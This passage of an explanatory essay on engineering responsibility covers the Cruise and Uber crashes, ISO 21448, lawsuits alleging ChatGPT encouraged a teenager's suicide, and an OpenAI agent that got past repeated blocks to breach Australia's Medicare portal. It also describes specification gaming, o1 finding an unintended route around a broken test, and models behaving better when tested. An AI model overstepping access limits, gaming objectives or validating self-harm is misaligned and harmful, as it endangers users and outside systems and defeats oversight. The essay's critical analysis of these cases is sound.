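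The drawback of such a rule is that a stationary car blocks traffic. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise's cars obstructing streets and emergency crews, and Koopman suspects this pressure influenced the design. He still thinks a brief wait for remote assistance would have been justified, which seems right because the assistants needed only a few seconds to connect.

### The recall and the penalties

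In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was after the collision.

The penalties were mainly for what Cruise had told regulators. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. In several of those briefings, Cruise's representatives played a video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's utilities commission considered a $1.5 million fine (Liedtke, *GM’s Mary Barra set on ‘righting the ship’ at Cruise*, 2023) but settled for $112,500. In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false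 report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

Uber had more warning of the gap in its software. On March 18, 2018, one of its self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, away from any crosswalk. The investigators' best-known finding was that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019).

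The final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is more exact. The software could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, switching instead between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it switched, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

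The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that false alarms would not cause violent maneuvers. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. The system reported no failures during the trip.

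Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, so the company knew about the danger and relied on the operator to handle it. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a video on a phone. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the operator-facing cameras.

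The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also cited consistent research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. An Arizona prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog USA (2019).

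If Ladd is right that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's, Vasquez's guilt does not excuse the engineers and managers. They relied on one person's attention to make up for a known weakness, and they could have foreseen a bored operator looking at a phone about as easily as a jaywalker.

### A standard for hazards without faults

Neither car broke down. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions and assumes that a system is safe when it works as intended. In June 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published a companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction.

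The standard covers the technology's limits, such as the lidars' poor view of a person lying against the front of the car. It also covers an "insufficiency of specification", which is a possibly incomplete specification that contributes to dangerous behavior. Either kind of weakness can stay hidden until a particular circumstance triggers it.

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The two crashes supply examples:

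| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a robotaxi pulls over after another car scrapes its side | Area 2: someone crosses in front of Uber's test car away from a crosswalk |
| Unknown | Area 4: a harmless situation that nobody has thought of | Area 3: a robotaxi pulls over with someone underneath |

Engineers have to shrink the two hazardous areas. They look systematically for hazards, for weaknesses in the sensors and planning software, and for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep instead of watching the road. If they find a danger, they can improve the system, restrict where it operates or hand control to a person. They then test the known scenarios, look for unknown ones through methods such as simulations and long road tests, and keep monitoring the cars after release. Discovering a danger moves it from area 3 to area 2, and fixing it moves it to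 area 1.

The standard was published too late to apply to Uber, and it formally covers only series-production vehicles, not experimental ones. Cruise's crash came about 15 months after publication.

### Leveson on flawed requirements

ISO 21448 lists *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in its bibliography. She has long argued that most accidents involving software result from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. In these accidents, the software meets its requirements, but the requirements omit something or rest on a wrong assumption about the machine or the people around it.

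One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false signal from the landing sensors as the legs unfolded. The software would have treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 meters above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors could produce such signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

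Much of Leveson's evidence comes from accident investigations like this one, but other researchers have counted errors. In 1993 Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and reported that the safety-related ones came mostly from requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and attributed 44% of them mainly to inadequate specifications, compared with 15% to design and implementation.

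These counts don't fully establish that most software accidents come from bad requirements. Lutz counted errors that testers caught, not accidents, and the British figure is below half and includes systems without software. The claim is also hard to disprove, because after almost any accident someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. And the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which Leveson helped to investigate, had programming errors. But the evidence is enough to show that engineers who check only whether a system matches its specification will miss a large share of the dangers.

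### What this means for the compliance view

ISO 21448 makes the compliance view hard to defend for engineers who work on automated driving. Under the standard, a specification can be a source of danger, and looking for gaps in it is part of the work. An engineer who does no more than build what the specification describes falls short of what the industry's own experts expect.

Someone who holds the compliance view could reply that this only makes the specification longer. An employer that adopts ISO 21448 has asked its engineers to search for gaps, so those who search have complied. That is fair, but anyone who says it has accepted most of the argument for the wider duty, because engineers who have to look for dangers that nobody has written down already owe something like it.

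The standard is voluntary, but a court might treat it as evidence of what competent engineers do, so a company that ignored it could find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care. No single engineer can carry out the whole search, so each is probably responsible for examining their own part of the system and reporting what they find. NSPE's ethics board similarly told the engineer in its self-driving case to propose further study if necessary.

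ISO 21448 does not apply to hospitals, but its method would suit the triage model. The unusual symptoms trigger a hidden weakness in the model, and engineers who looked for such triggers would have had a good chance of finding the 20% detection rate.

### When to stop looking

One objection is that no search can be complete. Stieb complained that engineers would have to answer for an undisclosed list of bad events, and nobody has seen a list of the events in area 3.

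ISO does not expect engineers to eliminate all risk. They set an acceptance criterion based on traffic statistics, such as no more than one accident in a certain number of kilometers. Then they choose a validation target, such as a number of hours of driving without dangerous behavior, that would make them confident enough that the system meets the criterion. Once they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, they can recommend release. This largely answers Stieb, because engineers can know when they have met a target.

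Road testing is a slow way to meet one, however. Suppose the criterion is fewer than one serious collision per 100 million miles. If collisions happened at random at exactly that rate, then:

chance of driving n million miles without one = e^(−n/100)

Engineers would need about 300 million miles without a serious collision to be 95% confident that the system met the criterion. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles before the crash. It later estimated that the flaw in its software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of driving five million miles without such a collision is between 61% and 95%, so Cruise would probably have missed the flaw through road testing alone. An engineer might have found it in an afternoon by asking what would happen if somebody was under the car when it pulled over.

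A target can also hide serious problems, as the hospital's 95% did. A fleet could meet a target for accidents per mile even if most of its victims were wheelchair users. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but in practice the company may set the target itself. Florman would presumably have wanted a regulator to set it.

Meeting the target does not give engineers a reason to ignore dangers they have already found. If someone at Cruise had noticed the problem with the pullover in 2022, its rarity would have been a poor excuse for leaving it alone, since a software update could fix it. One acceptance criterion ISO suggests is that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", which would have required Cruise to make the change.

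## The lawsuits over ChatGPT's written rules on suicide

Matthew and Maria Raine accuse OpenAI of writing a danger into its requirements, unlike Cruise's engineers, who apparently left one out of theirs. The Raines' son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, and in October their lawyers filed a longer version, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* (2025). The family alleges that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" and that part of the fault lay in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

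Adam's family says he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and that it became his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and urged him to keep his plans from his family.

OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the court that November, it called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides could be partly right about the chats, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and do harm in another.

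### What OpenAI changed in its rules

The family starts with guidelines from July 2022, which called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The family reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The wording seems narrower, because someone who writes that they feel suicidal is not necessarily asking for such content.

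OpenAI published the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The family alleges that OpenAI replaced a clear refusal with an instruction to keep talking because refusals made people use ChatGPT less. They quote an instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discusses mental health.

The sentence is genuine, but the family's quotation stops just before the next one, which in the text OpenAI (2024) published refers to a rule against enabling or encouraging self-harm. The document distinguishes rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The ban on enabling self-harm is a rule, while staying in the conversation is only a default. The example beside the ban shows the model refusing to discuss methods and offering support.

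The document does, however, mark as wrong an answer in which the model says it is uncomfortable talking about suicide and changes the subject. That answer would have been roughly right under the 2022 guidelines, as the family reads them.

The second alleged change came on February 12, 2025, two months before Adam died. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said the revision showed its commitment to customizability and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails in place. The family alleges that the revision removed suicide and self-harm from the list of "disallowed content" and only told the model to "take extra care" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

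Self-harm is indeed missing from that list. In the 2024 version, the ban was under the heading on information hazards, which the new list did include, so OpenAI does seem to have moved it. But the version that OpenAI (2025) published in February repeats the ban in the same words, under the heading about extra care: the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The ban has the highest level of authority, above the instruction to "never change or quit the conversation". The family's lawyers acknowledge the ban but argue that OpenAI knew it did not work.

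They also point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That increase would fit their account, but he could also have been getting worse for other reasons. They allege that ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him by January, which a February revision cannot explain.

### Whether ChatGPT worked as designed

If ChatGPT did help Adam plan his death, it broke one of the most authoritative rules in the Model Spec, so it is hard to say that it worked "exactly as designed" if the Model Spec was the design. OpenAI also admitted in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts came from guidelines it already used in training. In February 2025 it wrote that its production models did "not yet fully reflect" the new version.

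The family's claim makes more sense if the design includes everything else OpenAI chose, such as how it trained GPT-4o, the model's memory of earlier chats and its humanlike manner. A model that has learned to please people may agree with a despairing user even if doing so breaks OpenAI's written rules. In that case, the training objective was closer than the written rules to being the real specification.

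If ChatGPT broke the rules, the engineers who trained it did not deliver what the Model Spec asked for, so the compliance view does not excuse them. They would need another excuse, perhaps that nobody knew how to make a model follow its rules reliably. If ChatGPT followed the rules, the people who wrote them bear more of the responsibility.

### Rules that pull against each other

The family also alleges that no model could have followed all the rules at once. ChatGPT had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. It also had to "assume best intentions", but OpenAI forbade it to ask users about their intentions.

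The written rules mostly resolve these conflicts. A model can stay in a conversation and still refuse to give dangerous information, as people who answer crisis lines do. The ban on asking about intent comes from the February 2025 section on illicit behavior, and it applies only if no other rule forbids the answer. If two rules of the highest authority did conflict, the model was supposed to "default to inaction".

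In practice, the instruction to keep talking may still have been dangerous. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". So an instruction never to quit could keep a user talking for longer just as the safeguards weakened. Long conversations are risky even if the safeguards don't weaken:

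chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − pⁿ

Here p is the chance that the model handles one risky message safely, and n is the number of such messages. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If a model had a 99.9% chance of handling each such message safely, independently of the others, it would have a 31% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 377.

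Testing one message at a time would not reveal this. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-message test of requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it with multi-turn conversations. OpenAI probably chose difficult conversations, so the second figure is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o failed in ordinary use. But people in distress often talk to a chatbot at length, and a company that validated its model in realistic conditions would have tested long conversations.

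In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three AI judges often disagreed about what the Model Spec required, which is some evidence that it conflicts with itself. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. Adding versions in which the user favors one value gave them more than 410,000 scenarios.

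Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered a large set of these requests. An AI model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. They counted 1.5 or above as high, which is the result if six models score 1 and the other six score 4. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

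The researchers then checked the five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which all five were supposed to follow. The judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7% of the scenarios where these models disagreed least and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all seem to break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed them. One frequent conflict was between "assume best intentions" and the safety restrictions, and the Raines allege something similar.

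But five models can also fail together because their training had the same flaw. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers thought the Model Spec called for writing it. The 9.7% also includes answers that the judges found only ambiguous, and the researchers had designed the requests to be difficult. In a random sample of their scenarios, all five models failed only 1.1% of the time. Three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, or in its fellowship program, though the researchers say no other company had published a detailed model spec. The study supports the claim that the rules sometimes conflict, but it provides no evidence about whether a conflict caused anything ChatGPT told Adam.

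### Why matching the design is no defense

American law distinguishes two kinds of product defect. One is a manufacturing defect, which means the product departs from its intended design, like a car that leaves the factory missing a bolt. Courts then use the specification as the standard, and the manufacturer can win by showing that the product matched it.

A design defect, like the one Boyle's father alleged in the Marine helicopter, affects every unit. The injured person is complaining about the specification itself, so a manufacturer that proves its product matched the specification proves only that its other customers face the same danger. Gotterbarn's X-ray stand had no manufacturing defect, but a court could easily find its design defective.

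The Raines allege a defective design and a failure to warn, but not a manufacturing defect. OpenAI gave all its users the same GPT-4o, so a tendency to break its written rules in long conversations is arguably part of the design, although one could argue that a model that breaks those rules has departed from its intended design. OpenAI cannot say that it relied on a customer's plans, as Trail King did, because it wrote the Model Spec itself.

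### Two tests for a defective design

American courts mostly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. California's supreme court decided in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that an injured person can rely on either test. It also decided that under the risk-utility test, once the person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

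The first test seems to favor the Raines, if they can prove what they allege. Nobody needs technical knowledge to expect that a chatbot will not help a teenager plan his suicide. The test would work less well for the hospital's triage model. California's courts reserve it for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and few patients know how many unusual cases such a model should detect.

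The second test is harder to predict, because a chatbot that stays in the conversation may do a lot of good. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts and gets a flat refusal may not tell anyone else. In September 2025 Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He seems to have assumed that a tenth of the world uses ChatGPT and taken a tenth of the world's suicides, so the figure is not evidence that ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely. But it does suggest that many lives may depend on getting the rules right.

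Suppose 10,000 people in crisis talk to a chatbot. If it refuses to discuss suicide, it helps nobody and harms nobody. If it stays in the conversation, it helps 200 people and harms 20. Staying looks much better than refusing. But suppose the company could also have built a version that stays until a monitoring tool detects serious danger, then stops and directs the person to a crisis line. If that version helped 190 people and harmed two, the company could not defend its design merely by showing that it was better than refusing. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

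The Raines argue that OpenAI could have built something like this. They allege that its moderation tool flagged 23 of Adam's messages with more than 90% confidence but that nothing ended the conversations, although OpenAI had made ChatGPT automatically refuse requests for copyrighted material. They also cite clinicians who recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the user to a crisis line or someone they trust.

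An automatic cutoff would have drawbacks, however. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the cutoff wrongly stopped one user in 1,000, it would affect more than 900,000 people a week, some of whom might badly need to talk. OpenAI could win under either test if it persuaded a jury that the design did not cause Adam's death.

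### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Raines' strict liability claims, which do not require proof of carelessness, depend on ChatGPT being a product. American courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot also harms people mainly through words, but unlike a book, it responds to each user and can use what they said in earlier conversations.

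An early ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, personally, along with Google. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that she rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

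Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Under that approach, the Raines could probably sue over an instruction never to quit a conversation or over the lack of an automatic cutoff. They would have more trouble with a claim based only on what ChatGPT said.

At that stage, courts assume the allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what had happened to Garcia's son. The ruling also left open whether a Florida court had authority over the founders. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Shazeer and De Freitas were personally at fault.

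Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to PolitiFact. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the California cases now form a single coordinated proceeding, and that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more suits in San Francisco in October 2026. The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

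Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. That argument depends less on whether a chatbot is a product. A company with a reasonable design could still lose if it promised more safety than it delivered.

### Ten unnamed employees

The Raines have also sued ten OpenAI employees whose names they don't know. The complaint describes them as executives, officers, managers and engineers who took part in decisions to cut short GPT-4o's safety testing, overrule recommendations to delay its release, or put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. The Raines' lawyers can add the names if they learn them.

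An engineer would not be liable merely for having worked on GPT-4o. Strict liability normally falls on the businesses that make or sell a product, so the family would probably have to prove that a particular employee was negligent. They would need to show that the employee owed a duty of care to users like Adam and personally took part in the decision at issue. They would also need to show that a reasonably careful person in that job would have acted differently, and that this would probably have saved Adam's life.

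The result would depend heavily on what the employee did. Someone who wrote the instruction never to quit a conversation could point to the ban on enabling self-harm, which had more authority. A tester who knew that people had long conversations with ChatGPT, and who had time to test some, would have a weaker defense for trying only single messages. If managers had cut the testing short, the tester would have a better excuse. An engineer who recommended a delay and was overruled would probably have the best defense.

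By the family's account, the managers who set the release date may bear the most responsibility. The complaint quotes a remark that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". If accurate, the remark is much stronger evidence against those managers than against the people who ran the tests.

Causation would probably be the hardest thing to prove against any of them, since OpenAI denies that even the whole product caused the death.

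The compliance view makes it easy for employees at a company like this to pass responsibility around. Those who train a model can point to the colleagues who wrote the rules, who can answer that the trained model did not follow them. Both may be telling the truth. But someone on either team who knew that the safeguards weakened in long conversations, and that the rules directed the model to continue those conversations, had good reason to warn the other team.

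### Relying more on judgment

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since Adam died, and in one revision it added principles for users under 18, with extra care around self-harm and suicide. This addition would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that more protective rules were impossible, though it does not prove that the earlier versions were defective.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept firm boundaries but removed much of the detailed style guidance. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

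This could help with the kind of danger the Raines describe. Nobody can write a rule for every turn a conversation might take, and a model with good judgment might notice that continuing to talk was making things worse. But engineers will find it harder to check whether a model has met such a specification. They can count how often it ends a conversation about suicide, but whether it showed enough care is a matter of opinion, and Zhang and colleagues' judges struggled to agree even with a more detailed document. A doctor would also learn less from a list of values than from precise rules, which would matter if Congress passed the RISE Act's safe harbor for developers who publish a specification.

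An engineer asked to build a model that minimizes harm and shows care would struggle to claim that the model met its specification after it encouraged a suicidal teenager. The employer's specification would then include much of the engineer's wider duty. Families who sue may find fewer sentences like "never change or quit the conversation" to quote against the company, so they would have to rely more on the chats and on OpenAI's test results.

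## The AI agent that breached Australia's Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching the web and running programs. The Raines can quote sentences from OpenAI's rules, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have written anything that called for this break-in.

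According to the transcript of Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, OpenAI's researchers had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicine. It was repeatedly blocked and looked for workarounds. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it read parts of some program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

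OpenAI had not released this agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. The officials who ran the portal had not bought the agent or agreed to any terms, and did not know anyone was testing it.

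### Eighty-four days

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the breach. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know about it either. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

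Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The email it sent was five paragraphs long, so the extra weeks do not seem to have given the Australians much detail. During that time, the portal still had a weakness that somebody else could have found.

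Albanese announced an urgent review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offense. The government also told departments to check the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. The government plans a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

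### Getting the points without finishing the race

AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system meets its objective as written but defeats its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, and its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

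The Medicare breach fits this description only partly. The boat collected points and defeated the purpose of racing, whereas the Medicare agent pursued roughly what the researchers had asked for. But it kept going after it was blocked, when a human researcher would normally take for granted that a block means they should stop. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told the agent to stay out of private systems. If it had not, the task had the same weakness as the hospital's 95% requirement for its triage model, since both stated a result without limiting how to achieve it.

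How OpenAI scored the run would matter too. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the agent returned accurate spending figures, and not how it got them, could have marked the break-in as a success. Training on that score would then have made similar behavior more likely, even if nobody had written a harmful instruction.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In late September the Australian government said it would pursue criminal charges if it could, but it had not yet worked out who was legally responsible, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The philosopher Andreas Matthias predicted this kind of difficulty in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*.

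Matthias started from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about the machine to control it. A programmer who writes all of a program's rules can in principle work out what it will do. But a learning machine develops its own rules from experience, and its makers may be unable to predict its behavior even if they do their work perfectly. The person operating it cannot predict its behavior either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms that its traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

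The argument is fairly convincing about the researcher who asked for figures on medical spending, who could hardly have guessed that the request would lead to a breach of a foreign government's server. It is less convincing about whoever gave a model without the usual safeguards access to the open internet.

People who cannot predict what a machine will do usually know that they cannot, so running it anyway is a deliberate choice. Someone who keeps a tiger does not know when it will attack, but British and American law generally makes the keeper pay for the injuries because they chose to keep it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, made a similar point when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

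This reply leaves part of the gap open, because taking an unpredictable risk can be reasonable. Doctors prescribe drugs that occasionally cause severe reactions, and nobody blames them for a reaction that no test could have predicted. If OpenAI's engineers had weighed the risk sensibly and taken every precaution worth taking, and the agent had still broken in somewhere, Matthias might be right that no individual was to blame. The company could still owe compensation. But this gap would be much smaller than the one Matthias described, since it would cover only harms that happened even though people had been careful.

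Under Australia's proposed offense of failing to prevent harm by AI, a company's liability would depend on whether it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would presumably not have to show that anyone expected a break-in at the Medicare portal.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

People can also foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing its details. In 1958 Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while an eight-year-old boy was playing with it, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the boy's claim in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child.

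Whether an engineer could have foreseen the harm depends on how broadly it is described. "Something might go wrong" is true of every machine, and an engineer responsible for everything it covers would again face Stieb's undisclosed list. "The agent might read settings files on an Australian statistics portal" is too narrow for anyone to foresee. A sensible test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "An agent that meets a block may try to get past it" passes, because it suggests limiting which sites the agent can reach or stopping it after several refusals.

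OpenAI had some reason to expect this by June 2026. Its September 2024 safety report on the model o1 described a security exercise in which the computer o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another way into the testing system and got the answer from there. OpenAI considered the episode benign, and it happened inside a test environment, so it is weaker evidence than an earlier attack on an outside website would have been. But in both cases, a model that could not reach its goal by the expected route found another that nobody had intended.

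Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases do not prove that the Medicare breach was foreseeable. An incident in May could have warned OpenAI's engineers only if someone had noticed it before June 18, and OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach itself. The best-known case, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face, happened in July, too late to warn them.

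The 19 cases matter much more for future incidents. Engineers at any AI company can now read about them, so they would find it hard to call another break-in by an agent unforeseeable, though they could still say that of a harm unlike any of the 19. Publishing incidents makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance later, which gives companies an incentive to keep them private. That is a reason to make publication compulsory, so that candid companies are not the only ones to lose the excuse.

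### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose engineers have learned from these cases and build 10,000 simulated tasks in which an agent meets a block. It never breaks in. If the agent has a probability p of failing each test, independently of the others, then:

chance of no failures in 10,000 tests = (1 − p)^10,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. So the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but they cannot rule out a rate just under that. If people use the agent 100 million times a day, the tests leave room for:

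0.0003 × 100,000,000 = 30,000 failures a day

That figure is an upper limit. The true number could be zero, and many failures would do no damage. But the engineers cannot tell from these tests whether they are releasing an agent that never breaks in or one that does it thousands of times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, they would need about 300 million clean tests.

Cruise's road tests had the same arithmetic problem, but its cars drove a few million miles, whereas people can use a popular AI system more times within seconds of its release than testers did before it. At 100 million uses a day, people would use the agent 10,000 times in less than nine seconds.

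The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the engineers wrote only 100 different situations and had a program reword each one 100 times. If the agent nearly always does the same thing whatever the wording, they have in effect run about 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3%, or three million failures a day. A test also counts only the failures its scorer checks for, so an agent that found an unexpected way to cause harm could pass all 10,000. Finally, a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use, which makes the results even less reliable.

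Testing is still worthwhile. If the agent failed once in 100 attempts, 10,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the problem, and engineers who released it without testing would have no excuse. But engineers cannot discharge their whole duty before release if some dangers are too rare to appear until millions of people use the system. Somebody then has to watch for those dangers, warn the people at risk when one appears, and be able to stop the system. For an agent like OpenAI's, these duties begin before release, as soon as it can reach other people's computers.

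### Monitoring

Watching a system in use can reveal failures that testing missed. If the agent does fail 3 times in 10,000, reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions a day should find about two failures a week. To catch most of the 30,000 failures a day, though, the company would need automatic monitors. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless session in 1,000, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. If each reviewer could check 200 alarms a day, the company would need about 500 reviewers. Only the company can hire those reviewers or decide how much of its users' activity they may read.

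An individual engineer who runs an agent can make sure that it keeps a record of its actions and that someone reads a sample. The engineer can also set an alarm for when websites repeatedly refuse the agent. Such an alarm might well have gone off on June 18. It would also go off on many days when nothing was wrong, because websites often refuse automated visitors, so the engineer would need to look at what the agent did after each refusal.

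OpenAI's monitoring failed at the company level. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* cites a Reuters report that the July agent spent days hacking and that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over. It would be unfair to blame a single engineer for missing one run among billions if the company had given nobody the tools to search them. But an engineer who knew that nobody was checking the runs had a duty to say so.

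### Disclosure

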